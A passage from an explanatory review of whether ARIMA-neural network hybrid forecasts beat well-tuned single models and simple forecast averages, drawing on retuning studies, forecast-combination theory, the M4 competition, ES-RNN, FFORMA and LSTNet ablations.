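A hybrid's lower error means little if the models it is compared with were badly set up. Suppose an ARIMA model of monthly sales leaves out the December peak. The peak then remains in the residuals as a large, regular pattern. A network trained on them will probably learn it, and the hybrid's error will be far lower than ARIMA's. But a SARIMA model, or an ARIMA model with enough lags to reach back a year, might have captured the same pattern without a network. Sceptics suspect that many reported gains arise this way. They also argue that a well-chosen linear model leaves mostly noise in the residuals, and that fitting a network to noise makes the forecast worse.

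Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested both arguments in 2005 on nine monthly US series from a study by Zhang and Qi (2005). G. Peter Zhang, who co-wrote that study, had introduced the standard residual hybrid in 2003. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey concluded that single models "can be sufficient" and that hybrids are not always better, so a hybrid may still help on some series.

### Nine monthly series

Five of the series are Census Bureau sales figures, each 120 months long, and four are Federal Reserve production indices of 384 to 660 months. All nine end in December 2001, and the last twelve months form the test set.

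Taskaya-Temizel and Casey differenced each series and fitted an autoregression, using the corrected Akaike criterion to choose the number of lags, from 1 to 20. The chosen models had 11 to 15 lags, so they used about a year of past data. For the single network, they tried 256 configurations, with 2 to 32 lags and 2 to 32 hidden units, and trained each from 30 random starts, for a total of 7,680 networks per series. Their hybrid was Zhang's residual design with an autoregression as the linear part, and they searched the same 256 configurations for its network.

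The table gives the RMSE over the twelve test months. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's network and hybrid figures are averages over the 30 starts for the best configuration, while Zhang and Qi's are from their best run.

| Series | Autoregression, retuned | Network, retuned | Hybrid, retuned | Zhang and Qi's ARIMA | Zhang and Qi's network | Zhang and Qi's "hybrid" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 551.84 | 628.70 | 726.56 | 1,005.41 | 1,785.77 | 975.55 |
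| Hardware | 25.75 | 35.70 | 25.39 | 100.71 | 105.12 | 49.17 |
| Clothing | 350.49 | 372.50 | 381.76 | 519.60 | 1,117.72 | 315.43 |
| Furniture | 179.65 | 173.10 | 173.03 | 124.44 | 226.68 | 99.45 |
| Bookstores | 111.17 | 91.51 | 99.33 | 98.17 | 170.49 | 88.74 |
| Durable goods | 2.72 | 2.91 | 2.71 | 5.61 | 5.98 | 3.63 |
| Fuels | 1.53 | 1.64 | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.83 | 0.81 |
| Consumer goods | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.98 | 3.96 | 1.48 | 0.68 |
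| Total production | 0.85 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 8.94 | 1.62 | 0.85 |

The retuned hybrid had a lower error than the autoregression on six of the nine series, but five of those gains were under 4 per cent. The sixth was on bookstore sales, where the hybrid's error was 11 per cent lower, but the network alone had an even lower error. On the other three series, the hybrid's error was higher than the autoregression's, by 1 per cent on consumer goods, 9 per cent on clothing and 32 per cent on retail.

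Taskaya-Temizel and Casey count five series on which a single model beat the hybrid. Their averages show four, plus a near-tie on furniture, where the network's error was 173.10 and the hybrid's 173.03. The hybrid never reduced error by more than 2.4 per cent compared with the better single model. Over all nine series, its geometric mean error was about 2 per cent higher than the autoregression's. Without retail, it was about 1 per cent lower.

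Twelve test months are too few to establish differences of this size. The nine results also aren't independent, because every test covers the recession year 2001 and because total production includes durable and consumer goods.

A more serious weakness is that Taskaya-Temizel and Casey picked the network configuration with the lowest error on the test months, which a real forecaster could not do. This favoured the network and the hybrid over the autoregression, whose lags they chose without looking at the test data. With 256 configurations to pick from, a gain of 1 or 2 per cent could easily be luck. The hybrid's losses are harder to dismiss, because on retail, clothing and consumer goods none of the 256 configurations gave a hybrid with a lower average error than the autoregression.

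### What better tuning changed

Zhang and Qi's hybrid had a lower error than both their ARIMA model and their network on all nine series. Against the retuned autoregression, a single linear model which uses no network, the hybrid had a lower error on five series, tied on one and had a higher error on three. On total production, the hybrid reduced ARIMA's RMSE by 90 per cent, from 8.94 to 0.85, but the retuned autoregression also scored 0.85. On hardware, the hybrid halved ARIMA's error from 100.71 to 49.17, but the retuned autoregression's error was 25.75.

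The retuned autoregression had a lower error than Zhang and Qi's ARIMA on seven series, by 6 to 90 per cent. Their ARIMA was better on furniture and bookstores. The networks improved on every series, by 10 to 67 per cent. These changes are much larger than most of the differences between the retuned hybrid and the retuned autoregression, so on these series how a model was set up mattered more than whether it was a hybrid.

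Much of the networks' improvement probably came from how Taskaya-Temizel and Casey removed the trend. Zhang and Qi had found that networks cannot learn trends or seasons well from raw data, and that removing both before training works best. Zhang and Qi removed the trend by subtracting a straight line. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey compared this with differencing, which gave lower errors, averaged over all 256 configurations, on eight of the nine series (all but clothing). On total production, the average error was 1.95 with differencing and 3.42 with a straight line.

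Qi and Zhang (2008) later reached a similar conclusion in *Trend Time–Series Modeling and Forecasting With Neural Networks*. They simulated 100 series from each of eight kinds of process, with trends that were straight, curved, random or broken. Differencing the data before giving it to a network often worked best whatever the true trend, and it also worked best on US gross national product. The networks in their 2005 study had therefore started at a disadvantage.

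The number of lags also mattered. On bookstore sales, errors were much larger when the network received fewer than twelve months of past values. The best networks were usually small, with two hidden units on seven of the nine series. Taskaya-Temizel, Casey and Ahmad (2005), in *Pre-processing inputs for optimally-configured time-delay neural networks*, developed a procedure for choosing the number of lags. A Fourier transform finds the cycles in the series, and their length sets the number of lags. On five well-known data sets, single networks configured this way forecast better than existing hybrids. With this procedure, forecasters don't need to try hundreds of configurations on the test data.

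On five series, Zhang and Qi's hybrid still had a lower error than any of the retuned models had on average, and on fuels its error was about half as large. Comparing a best run with averages favours the hybrid, but that probably doesn't explain a gap of this size. However, the model that Taskaya-Temizel and Casey call Zhang and Qi's hybrid doesn't seem to be a residual hybrid. It used X-11, the Census Bureau's seasonal adjustment method, to prepare the data. This makes it closer to a single network with carefully prepared inputs, so its success is weak evidence for correcting ARIMA's residuals.

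### How a correction can do harm

The hybrid performed worst on retail sales. Taskaya-Temizel and Casey plotted the autoregression's residuals against the network's forecasts of them. The two were somewhat correlated but diverged in the later months. Overall, the forecasts were further from the true residuals than a constant forecast of zero would have been.

The size of the network probably explains much of this. The best configuration for retail had 28 lagged residuals as inputs and two hidden units, which makes 61 weights if every unit has a constant. Only 56 training examples remain after excluding the validation and test months and the months lost to differencing and the two sets of lags. With more weights than examples, the network could easily overfit.

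More data doesn't always solve the problem. Thielbar and Dickey (2011), in *Neural Networks for Time Series Forecasting*, studied one of the simplest possible networks, with one lag, one hidden unit and a linear term. They simulated series of 1,000 values from the network's own equation and then tried to recover its parameters. The estimation often failed to converge even when it started from the true values, and some of the estimates it did produce were absurd. With some parameter settings, an ordinary autoregression with one lag fitted the data almost as well as the true model. A network can therefore add almost nothing to a linear forecast even when the series is nonlinear by construction.

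A companion study, Taşkaya Temizel and Ahmad's *Are ARIMA neural network hybrids better than single models?* (2005), found that a nonlinear component can make a hybrid less accurate. On benchmark economic and financial series, a network combined with a plain autoregression did better than a more complex hybrid built on ARIMA. The better model was itself a hybrid, so the result suggests that simpler hybrids may be safer, but not that a single model is enough.

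### When a linear model still wins

Zhang first tested his hybrid on three series, two of which, sunspots and lynx, are textbook examples of nonlinear behaviour. Terui and van Dijk (2002), in *Combined forecasts from linear and nonlinear time series models*, compared these two series with eight US economic series. They used no neural network and no residual correction, so their study is relevant only to the broader idea that adding a nonlinear model to a linear one improves forecasts.

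Terui and van Dijk combined forecasts from a linear autoregression and two nonlinear variants of it, using weights that were either fixed or allowed to change over time. The first variant, a threshold model, switches between two sets of coefficients depending on whether an earlier value was above or below a certain level. The second, an exponential model, changes its coefficients smoothly with the size of an earlier value.

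On the data used for fitting, the combination with changing weights had the smallest error on all ten series and the linear model had the largest. In forecasts up to ten steps ahead, the combination remained clearly better on lynx, where the linear model's error was 46 to 102 per cent higher. But on sunspots, the linear model was the best one year ahead, with less than a third of the combination's error, and the worst at every longer horizon.

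The combination did less well on the economic series. For US consumer prices, its error was 42 per cent lower than the linear model's when fitted to past data, but the linear model forecast better at six of the ten horizons. One of those six may be a misprint, because the ratio of the two errors falls from 0.97 at seven years to 0.15 at eight and then rises to 1.32 at nine. Terui and van Dijk had classed consumer prices as highly nonlinear because all four statistical tests rejected linearity. So even strong evidence of nonlinearity in past data does not guarantee that a nonlinear component will improve forecasts.

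A single nonlinear model can also outperform a combination. For the velocity of money, the rate at which money changes hands, the exponential model's error was 36 to 55 per cent of the combination's for forecasts five or more years ahead. Across the ten series, Terui and van Dijk found that combining was often a good strategy but not always the best. Their results count against the claim that mixing linear and nonlinear models always helps, but they don't show that a single model is usually enough.

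### Three extra months of sunspots

The more recent *Data-Driven Forecasting of Sunspot Cycles* (Xu, Jain and Xing, 2024) shows how unstable a hybrid's long-range forecasts can be. Xu, Jain and Xing forecast monthly sunspot numbers twenty years ahead. They used SARIMA with a 140-month season, close to the Sun's eleven-year cycle, and forecast the residuals with a random forest, a machine-learning method that averages many decision trees.

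Using data up to May 2023, the hybrid predicted that the next solar cycle, Cycle 26, would peak at 141 sunspots in September 2037. Sunspot numbers were unusually high from June to August 2023. When Xu and colleagues added those three months to a record that starts in 1749, the forecast peak rose to 301, although its date moved by only two months. The forecast also depended heavily on how they transformed the data. They had taken square roots before fitting to make the distribution less skewed. Using a power of 0.38 instead of 0.5 raised the forecast peak from 141 to 205.

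The hybrid may not have had much to learn from the residuals. Xu and colleagues summarised past residuals by their averages, extremes and spread, and the better of two regressions on these summaries explained less than 0.5 per cent of the variation. This doesn't prove that the residuals were unpredictable, because a random forest can find nonlinear relationships that such regressions miss, but it is a poor sign for a model whose second stage depends on predicting them.

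It's hard to say how much of the instability came from the second stage. SARIMA forecasts build on the latest values and differences, so three very high months could have raised the forecast even without the random forest. Twenty years is also far beyond the range at which a residual correction normally works. The study is a good reason to distrust long-range forecasts from a hybrid like this one, but it provides little evidence about forecasts one month ahead. Xu and colleagues suggest adding solar physics to the model instead of giving up on hybrids.

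### The proponents' reply

Proponents of hybrids have conceded part of the sceptics' case. Büyükşahin and Ertekin repeat, almost word for word, Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's warning that ARIMA's residuals may contain no valid nonlinear pattern. Proponents blame the way earlier hybrids were built, and Büyükşahin and Ertekin say that how a series is split and how its parts are recombined are key factors in accuracy. On this view, the problem lies in adding a correction to ARIMA's forecast, or in poor tuning, but not in hybrids in general. Khashei and Bijari, for example, use a different design, in which ARIMA prepares the inputs of a network that makes the final forecast.

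The objection about the additive design is partly fair, since Taskaya-Temizel and Casey tested only additive hybrids and acknowledged that they had covered a limited subset. But the hybrid's failure on the retail data seems to come more from a network with too many weights than from wrongly assuming that the linear and nonlinear components add. Khashei and Bijari's design usually has even more weights to estimate. The objection would be stronger if someone had shown that such a design beats the retuned autoregression on the same nine series.

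Poor tuning is a less convincing explanation, because the hybrid's network got the same search over 256 configurations as the single network, and the same unfair help from the test data. The linear stage may have been at fault on some series. On retail, furniture and fuels, the best residual networks used 18 to 28 lags, which Taskaya-Temizel and Casey took as a sign that the autoregression had missed some long cycles. But a better linear stage would have improved the autoregression's own forecasts as well as the hybrid's. Anyone who dismisses a hybrid's failure because it was poorly tuned should also dismiss its wins over single models that were tuned with less care.

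A forecaster can reduce the risk of a worse forecast by keeping the correction only if it lowers the error on validation data. That check is unreliable on a series like retail, where Taskaya-Temizel and Casey had only twelve validation months. It would work better on the four long production indices, where more months could be set aside, but the decision would hardly have mattered there because the hybrid's error was within 2.4 per cent of the autoregression's on all four.

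## The case for averaging forecasts or training both parts together

Some researchers argue that combining models might improve forecasts even if ARIMA's residuals contain no nonlinear pattern, because different models make different mistakes, which partly cancel in an average, and because a single training procedure can fit the statistical and neural parts to each other. By contrast, both sides of the dispute over residual hybrids assume that such a hybrid works, if it works at all, because ARIMA models the linear part of a series and the network models the rest.

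The shop's forecasts illustrate the first reason. ARIMA's forecast was 1.4 units too high and the network's own forecast was 1.0 too low, so their average was only 0.2 too high. One day is not enough to show that averaging works in general, but some short algebra gives the conditions under which it helps over many days.

### How two forecasts can beat the better one

Bates and Granger (1969) combined two sets of forecasts of airline passenger numbers and found that the mixture could have a lower mean squared error than either set. Let $e_1$ be ARIMA's error and $e_2$ the network's, with variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ and correlation $\rho$, and suppose that neither forecast is too high or too low on average. If ARIMA gets the weight $w$ and the network gets $1-w$, the combined error is $w e_1 + (1-w) e_2$, and its variance is

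$$\sigma_c^2 = w^2\sigma_1^2 + (1-w)^2\sigma_2^2 + 2w(1-w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2$$

This is a U-shaped curve in $w$. Its lowest point is where the derivative is zero:

$$2w\sigma_1^2 - 2(1-w)\sigma_2^2 + 2(1-2w)\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2 = 0$$

Solving for $w$ gives the best weight, and putting that weight back into the first equation gives the lowest variance:

$$w^* = \frac{\sigma_2^2 - \rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}, \qquad \sigma_*^2 = \frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2(1-\rho^2)}{\sigma_1^2 + \sigma_2^2 - 2\rho\sigma_1\sigma_2}$$

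The best mixture can't be worse than the better forecast, because $w=1$ and $w=0$ are among the weights to choose from. SMU's lecture notes *Combination of Forecasts* call this result "Diversification Pays".

How much averaging reduces error depends mostly on the correlation between the two models' errors. Suppose the shop's ARIMA forecasts have an RMSE of 3 units and its network forecasts an RMSE of 4.

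| Correlation of the errors | Best weight on ARIMA | RMSE with the best weight | RMSE with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.64 | 2.40 | 2.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 2.88 | 3.04 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 3.28 |
| 0.9 | 1.53 | 2.84 | 3.41 |

With uncorrelated errors, even the plain average is much better than ARIMA alone. At a correlation of 0.5, the best mixture beats ARIMA by 4 per cent, and the plain average is slightly worse than ARIMA. At 0.75, which is the ratio of the two RMSEs, including the network does not improve on ARIMA. Above that, the formula gives the network a negative weight, so the combined forecast moves away from the network's. The algebra is correct, but using a negative weight is dangerous in practice. If the shop gave ARIMA a weight of 1.53 and the true correlation was 0.75, its RMSE would be 3.31, which is 10 per cent worse than ARIMA's.

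Equal weights do better when the two models are closer in accuracy. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the plain average beats ARIMA as long as the network's RMSE is less than 30 per cent higher than ARIMA's. At a correlation of 0.9, the network's RMSE has to be less than about 5 per cent higher.

Forecast errors are often highly correlated. Wang, Hyndman and colleagues (2022) explain in *Forecast combinations*, a review of fifty years of research, that forecasts ideally fall on opposite sides of the truth but rarely do, because forecasters usually build their models in similar ways from overlapping information. For example, two models fitted to the same past sales will both miss a sudden rush of customers. They nevertheless conclude that combined forecasts are, on average, substantially more accurate than the individual forecasts in them. One reason is that real series change their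 behaviour, and models that adapt at different speeds make errors at different times.

### Why equal weights are hard to beat

In practice, forecasters don't know the variances and the correlation, so they have to estimate them from past errors. The estimated weights should still beat equal ones if there are enough data, but many studies have found that they often don't. Stock and Watson named this the "forecast combination puzzle" in 2004.

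Claeskens, Magnus and colleagues, in *The forecast combination puzzle*, explain it by treating the weight as a random quantity. If the estimated weight is independent of the forecasts it multiplies, the variance of the combined error rises by

$$\text{Var}(w) \times \text{Var}(e_1 - e_2)$$

Equal weights avoid this penalty because nobody has to estimate them. A simple way to estimate the weight, described in the SMU notes, is to regress $y - f_2$ on $f_1 - f_2$, where $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the two forecasts. With $n$ independent past errors, the variance of that estimate is roughly $\sigma_*^2 / (n\,\text{Var}(e_1-e_2))$, so the penalty is about $\sigma_*^2/n$. Estimating the weight from twelve past months therefore adds about 8 per cent to the error variance, and estimating it from thirty adds about 3 per cent. When the two models are equally accurate, equal weights are best whatever the correlation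 between their errors, so estimating the weight adds variance without any benefit.

A simulation by Claeskens and colleagues gives almost the same figure. They generated series from an autoregression with two lags and combined two forecasts, one based on the latest value and one on the value before it. They estimated the weight from 30 observations and repeated this a million times. When both coefficients were 0.4, the two forecasts were equally accurate, and estimated weights gave a variance 3.5 per cent higher than equal weights did. When the coefficients were 0.5 and −0.9, one forecast was much better than the other, and estimated weights gave a variance 16 per cent lower. So equal weights are a good default unless one model is clearly worse than the other.

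Another compromise is to ignore the correlation and weight each forecast by the inverse of its mean squared error. These weights always lie between zero and one and vary less from sample to sample. In the simulation, they performed 0.2 per cent worse in the first case and achieved most of the gain in the second, with a variance 14 per cent lower.

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) lists changes in how the data arise, alongside estimation error, as a cause of the puzzle, since a weight that was right for the last five years may be wrong for the next one. Differences due to the weights are also hard to detect. According to *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2023), uncertainty about the models themselves can easily swamp these differences even when they are large. Beating the plain average on one short test set is therefore very weak evidence that a weighting scheme is better.

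### A fairer benchmark for residual hybrids

Once ARIMA and neural network forecasts exist, averaging them takes one line of code. The average may beat both models without any theory about linear and nonlinear parts, so beating each model separately is not enough to justify a residual hybrid.

The average is itself a correction to ARIMA, because

$$w f_1 + (1-w) f_2 = f_1 + (1-w)(f_2 - f_1)$$

Averaging with equal weights moves ARIMA's forecast halfway towards the network's. If the weight is estimated instead, averaging is equivalent to predicting ARIMA's residual from the gap between the two forecasts. This requires only one coefficient, whereas the residual network that did so badly on US retail sales had 61.

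One can use the published errors of ARIMA and a neural network to calculate how weakly correlated those errors must be for the plain average of the two forecasts to beat a reported hybrid. In Büyükşahin and Ertekin's rerun on sunspots, the average would have beaten Zhang's hybrid at any correlation below about 0.75. The correlation between two models' errors on the same sunspot record could be above or below that. On the lynx series, the correlation would have to be below 0.47, so the hybrid would probably still beat the average.

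The hybrid compares less well with a plain average on Taskaya-Temizel and Casey's nine monthly US series. The RMSE of an average of two forecasts is never higher than the average of their RMSEs, however correlated their errors are. Averaging the autoregression and the network would therefore have given an RMSE of at most 590 on retail sales, where the hybrid's was 727, and at most 361 on clothing, where the hybrid's was 382, so the average must have been better on both. On five other series, it would have been better if the correlation between the two models' errors was below roughly 0.84 to 0.93, depending on the series. On the remaining two, hardware and total production, the correlation would have had to be below 0.5.

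These calculations show that on several of the series most often cited in this debate, a residual hybrid may improve on its component models no more than a plain average of their forecasts would. Confirming this would require running the comparison.

### The M4 competition

The largest test of combining was the M4 competition of 2018, the fourth of the forecasting competitions that Spyros Makridakis started in 1982. Contestants had to forecast the next values of 100,000 undated time series from business, finance, demography and other fields. About 95 per cent of the series were yearly, quarterly or monthly. The main benchmark, called Comb, was the simple average of three versions of exponential smoothing.

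*The M4 Competition* (2018), the organisers' first account, reports that 12 of the 17 most accurate methods were combinations of mostly statistical models. None of the six pure machine-learning entries beat the Comb benchmark, and only one beat Naïve 2, a naive forecast with a seasonal adjustment. The winner, Slawek Smyl's hybrid of exponential smoothing and an LSTM, had an error close to 10 per cent lower than Comb's.

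*The M4 competition* (Makridakis and Petropoulos, 2020) gives the margin as 9.4 per cent, and 19.3 per cent against Naïve 2. The measure was symmetric MAPE, which divides each absolute error by the average of the actual and forecast values. On average, the top sixteen methods beat Comb by 4.5 per cent. These margins are smaller than the 40 or 70 per cent reductions in some papers on hybrids, but far more trustworthy, because they come from 100,000 series instead of one and the contestants didn't have the test values when they submitted their forecasts.

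Simple combinations also did well. Wang and colleagues note that an equal-weight combination came third on the yearly series and that the median of four simple models came sixth in the competition's ranking of point forecasts. The top two methods needed far more computing. According to SAS's *M4 forecasting competition results and commentary* (2020), they took 6 and 32 days to forecast all 100,000 series, while the naive forecast took 12 seconds.

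### How Smyl's hybrid works

*A hybrid method of exponential smoothing and recurrent neural networks for time series forecasting* (Smyl, 2020) describes the winning method, ES-RNN, which works as follows for a monthly series.

1. Exponential smoothing tracks the level of the series, $l_t$, and a seasonal factor for each month, $s_t$:

$$l_t = \alpha\frac{y_t}{s_t} + (1-\alpha)\,l_{t-1}, \qquad s_{t+12} = \beta\frac{y_t}{l_t} + (1-\beta)\,s_t$$

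2. The method takes a window of recent values, divides each by the latest level and by its own month's seasonal factor, and takes logarithms. Series measured in dozens and series measured in millions now look alike.

3. An LSTM shared by all the monthly series reads these windows and predicts the next 18 months on the same scale.

4. The method reverses step 2, so the forecast for $h$ months ahead is $\exp(\text{network output}) \times l_t \times s_{t+h}$.

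5. One training procedure lowers one loss by adjusting the network's weights together with each series' own two smoothing coefficients and twelve starting seasonal factors.

6. The final forecast is an average over several trained copies of the model.

Suppose a shop's level was 100 units in November, its December factor is 1.25, and it sells 130 units in December. Seasonally adjusted sales are 130 ÷ 1.25 = 104. With $\alpha = 0.3$, the new level is 0.3 × 104 + 0.7 × 100 = 101.2. If the January factor is 0.8 and the network outputs 0.02 for January, the forecast is exp(0.02) × 101.2 × 0.8, or 82.6 units. If the network output were zero, the forecast would be 81.0, the same as exponential smoothing without a trend. The network therefore supplies the trend, which is why Smyl removed the usual straight-line trend from the smoothing equations.

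This resembles a residual hybrid, with the correction multiplied instead of added. It differs in step 5, where training uses forecast errors to adjust $\alpha$, $\beta$ and the seasonal factors as well as the network, so that the smoothing equations come to prepare data in a form that suits the network. Smyl argues that ordinary seasonal adjustment is adequate but not ideal, because it was not designed for neural networks and tends to be least reliable at the end of a series, where the forecast begins.

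The loss is close to absolute error. Smyl found that the method forecast too high, probably because of the logarithms, so he penalized overestimates slightly more than underestimates. He also added a penalty for a jagged level. Without it, the network tended to overfit leftover seasonal variation instead of predicting the trend, and Smyl thinks he might not have won.

Sharing the network across series makes an LSTM practical here, because a monthly series in M4 could have as few as 42 values, far too few to train one. But Smyl, Ranganathan and Pasqua (2018) write in *M4 Forecasting Competition* that networks trained across many series tend to average their responses too much, which makes the forecasts too general for each series. Giving each series its own smoothing coefficients and seasonal factors was meant to fix that.

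Smyl's winning M4 entry was both a jointly trained hybrid and a combination of forecasts. He trained each model six to nine times from different random starts and averaged the results. Within each run, he also averaged the forecasts from the last four or five passes through the data. For the yearly, weekly, daily and hourly series, he trained several networks at once, let each specialise in the series it forecast best, and averaged the forecasts from the best few networks for each series.

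Smyl's hybrid model was less accurate than the best benchmarks on daily and weekly data. Smyl later traced much of this shortfall to smoothing coefficients that changed too slowly during training, and tripling their learning rate closed the gap.

### How the runner-up learned its weights

The second-placed entry, later published as *FFORMA* (Montero-Manso, Athanasopoulos and colleagues, 2020), is a weighted average of separate forecasts. *Methodology* (Montero-Manso, 2018) lists nine methods in the pool, including ARIMA, exponential smoothing, a small neural network with one hidden layer, and the naive and seasonal naive forecasts.

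The weights differ from series to series. The method first computes 42 features of a series, such as its length, the strength of its trend and season, and a measure of nonlinearity. A set of decision trees turns the features into one score for each forecasting method, and a formula called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that add up to one:

$$w_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_j e^{a_j}}$$

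With three methods and scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, the weights would be 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09.

To train the trees, Montero-Manso held back the last stretch of each series, forecast it with all nine methods and recorded their errors. The trees then learned to choose weights that make the weighted average of those errors small. This average differs from the error of the combined forecast because it doesn't reflect whether the methods' mistakes cancel. In Bates and Granger's terms, it leaves out the correlations, much like the compromise weights that did well in Claeskens and colleagues' simulation.

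FFORMA's success is consistent with the combination puzzle. Estimated weights usually fail to beat a simple average because they are based on a few dozen errors from one series. FFORMA's trees learned from tens of thousands of series, so estimating the weights reduced accuracy much less.

Using a more varied pool of models may help further. Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, beat FFORMA on the M4 data with a more diverse set of models. But they also replaced the hand-picked features with automatically generated ones, so the improvement can't be attributed to diversity alone.

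### From M4 back to ARIMA hybrids

INSEAD Knowledge, a business school's magazine, summed up M4 by calling hybrids and combinations "the way forward", but the winning hybrid differs from ARIMA-network designs in almost every respect. It used exponential smoothing instead of ARIMA, trained both parts together, shared one network among thousands of series and averaged the forecasts of many copies. Its 9.4 per cent margin is for the whole method and can't be credited to any one of these features. A hospital with 120 months of admissions can use exponential smoothing and train both parts together, but it doesn't have thousands of related series to train on.

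The M4 organisers were also critical of ARIMA. Makridakis and Petropoulos recall a 1979 study in which it did slightly worse than Naïve 2, and they repeat a commentator's verdict that the time had come for its "death knell". That verdict goes too far, because ARIMA was one of the nine methods averaged in FFORMA, the second-best entry. FFORMA is also the closest M4 came to testing a combination of ARIMA and a neural network. Its result supports averaging the two along with seven other methods, but it did not test training a network on ARIMA's residuals.

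The failure of the six pure machine-learning entries is weaker evidence than it looks. The sample is small, and Smyl stresses that networks depend heavily on careful data preparation. Pure networks have done better since, as a later section describes.

### Taking the hybrids apart

Separating the causes requires ablations, which remove one component of a model and measure how much worse it performs. Two years after M4, *Industrial Forecasting with Exponentially Smoothed Recurrent Neural Networks* (2020) still described the merit of combining exponential smoothing with recurrent networks as promising but "poorly understood".

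The most relevant ablation for ARIMA predates M4 and comes from *Modeling Long- and Short-Term Temporal Patterns with Deep Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced LSTNet, a neural network with a built-in autoregression. The neural part uses recurrent layers similar to LSTMs and can use information from the same hour on earlier days. The linear part is a weighted sum of recent values. LSTNet adds the two outputs and trains both parts against one loss, so it is close to a jointly trained version of Zhang's sum.

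The table shows errors for forecasts 24 steps ahead, which means 24 hours for traffic and electricity, four hours for solar power and 24 days for exchange rates. The error measure is based on squared errors and scaled so that zero is a perfect forecast and 1 equals the error from always predicting the average of the test data.

| Data | Autoregression alone | Recurrent network alone | LSTNet | LSTNet against the better one |
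|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power, 137 plants | 0.870 | 0.485 | 0.464 | 4% lower |
| Road traffic, 862 sensors | 0.629 | 0.563 | 0.497 | 12% lower |
| Electricity, 321 customers | 0.105 | 0.130 | 0.101 | 4% lower |
| Exchange rates, 8 currencies | 0.0445 | 0.0626 | 0.0449 | 1% higher |

LSTNet was the most accurate model on the three data sets with strong daily patterns. On exchange rates, which have no such pattern, it did no better than the autoregression. On most data sets, accuracy fell most when the researchers removed the autoregressive part, even though they enlarged the rest of the model to keep the number of parameters similar.

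They include the autoregression because a network's output responds poorly when the scale of a series changes, while an autoregression's forecast rises in step with its inputs. This reason has little to do with dividing a series into linear and nonlinear patterns. In one electricity series, consumption jumped after about 1,000 hours. The full model followed the jump, but the version without the autoregression didn't. They then simulated a series whose level kept rising, and a plain recurrent network failed on the test period in the same way. A network trained on differenced data, or on data divided by a recent level as in ES-RNN, might need the linear part less.

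*ETSformer* (2022) reports a similar experiment on a transformer, a newer type of network, with exponential smoothing built in. Removing the seasonal component more than quadrupled the mean squared error on electricity data and more than doubled it on traffic data. On one of the other data sets, removing the level component caused a similarly large increase. Removing the growth component raised the error by only 2 to 11 per cent. As in ES-RNN, the classical parts seem to be useful because they model level and season, while the network can model most of the trend.

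Neither ablation shows that joint training is better than fitting the two parts separately, because each removes one part entirely. Smyl's earlier work suggests that it might be. Before M4, he built networks for the previous competition's data, first removing seasonality with a standard statistical procedure. They beat classical methods on yearly series, which have no seasonality, but not on monthly ones. He moved the seasonal adjustment inside the training to address this. But he also changed much else between the two models, so the improvement can't be attributed to joint training alone.

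*A Hybrid Residual Dilated LSTM end Exponential Smoothing Model for Mid-Term Electric Load Forecasting* (2020) applied Smyl's design to monthly electricity demand in 35 European countries, using data up to 2013 to forecast the twelve months of 2014. The hybrid's MAPE was 4.48 per cent, compared with 5.05 for exponential smoothing, 5.65 for ARIMA and 6.11 for a plain LSTM.

The same study included hybrids whose parts were fitted separately. Exponential smoothing forecast the next year's average demand and its spread, and a second model forecast the pattern of demand within the year. Adding exponential smoothing in this way cut a multilayer perceptron's error from 5.27 to 4.80 per cent. The best of these hybrids used no neural network. It forecast the pattern with a weighted average of similar past years and had an error of 4.37 per cent. That is slightly lower than the jointly trained model's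 error, although a difference of 0.11 points in one test year doesn't establish which method is more accurate.

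## Whether ARIMA's errors contain a pattern a network can learn

The network in Zhang's residual hybrid is trained only on ARIMA's residuals, so the hybrid, unlike a forecast combination, depends on what they contain. Proponents expect a nonlinear pattern, while sceptics expect mostly noise. Even if there is a pattern, a network that learns it badly can make the forecasts worse than ARIMA's alone.

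### How strong the pattern has to be

Let $r$ be ARIMA's error and $c$ the network's correction, so that the hybrid's error is $r - c$. The earlier expansion of the hybrid's MSE shows when it is lower than ARIMA's:

$$E[r^2] - 2E[rc] + E[c^2] < E[r^2] \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad E[rc] > \tfrac{1}{2}E[c^2]$$

To see where a gain comes from, split the error into two parts, $r = g + u$. Here $g$ is the average value of the next error given the network's inputs, and $u$ is noise that those inputs can't predict. The network has to estimate $g$ from limited data, so its correction is $c = g + d$, where $d$ is its estimation error. The hybrid's error is then $u - d$. On new data, $u$ is uncorrelated with both $g$ and $d$, so the cross terms vanish:

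$$E[r^2] = E[g^2] + E[u^2], \qquad E[(r-c)^2] = E[u^2] + E[d^2]$$

$$\text{gain} = E[g^2] - E[d^2]$$

The gain is the predictable variance minus the network's estimation variance. (If the network is too simple to represent the pattern, the second term also includes that systematic error.)

Suppose ARIMA's MSE is 100, of which 4 is predictable and 96 is noise. If the network's estimation variance is 6, the hybrid's MSE is 96 + 6 = 102, which is 2 per cent worse than ARIMA's even though the pattern is real and the network has partly learned it.

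The training data would give the opposite impression. In a linear regression with $k$ coefficients and $n$ observations, estimating the coefficients raises the error on new data above the noise variance by roughly $k/n$ times that variance, and lowers the training error below it by about the same amount. The hybrid's MSE would therefore be about 90 on the training data and 102 on new data. By this rule, a pattern worth 4 per cent improves forecasts only if there are more than 24 observations per coefficient. Networks don't follow the rule exactly, because stopping the training early limits how far the weights can move. It still helps explain the failure on US retail sales, where the residual network had more weights than training examples.

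Applying only part of the correction can improve the forecast in this example. If $d$ is unrelated to $g$, then $E[rc]$ is 4 and $E[c^2]$ is 10, so the best fraction to apply is 40 per cent, which lowers the MSE from 100 to 98.4. In practice, the forecaster has to estimate this fraction from validation data. When the residuals are pure noise, the best fraction is zero, and *Data-driven jet fuel demand forecasting* (2025), which pairs a seasonal ARIMA model with an LSTM, warns that adding the network may then degrade the forecast.

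### Uncorrelated residuals can still contain a pattern

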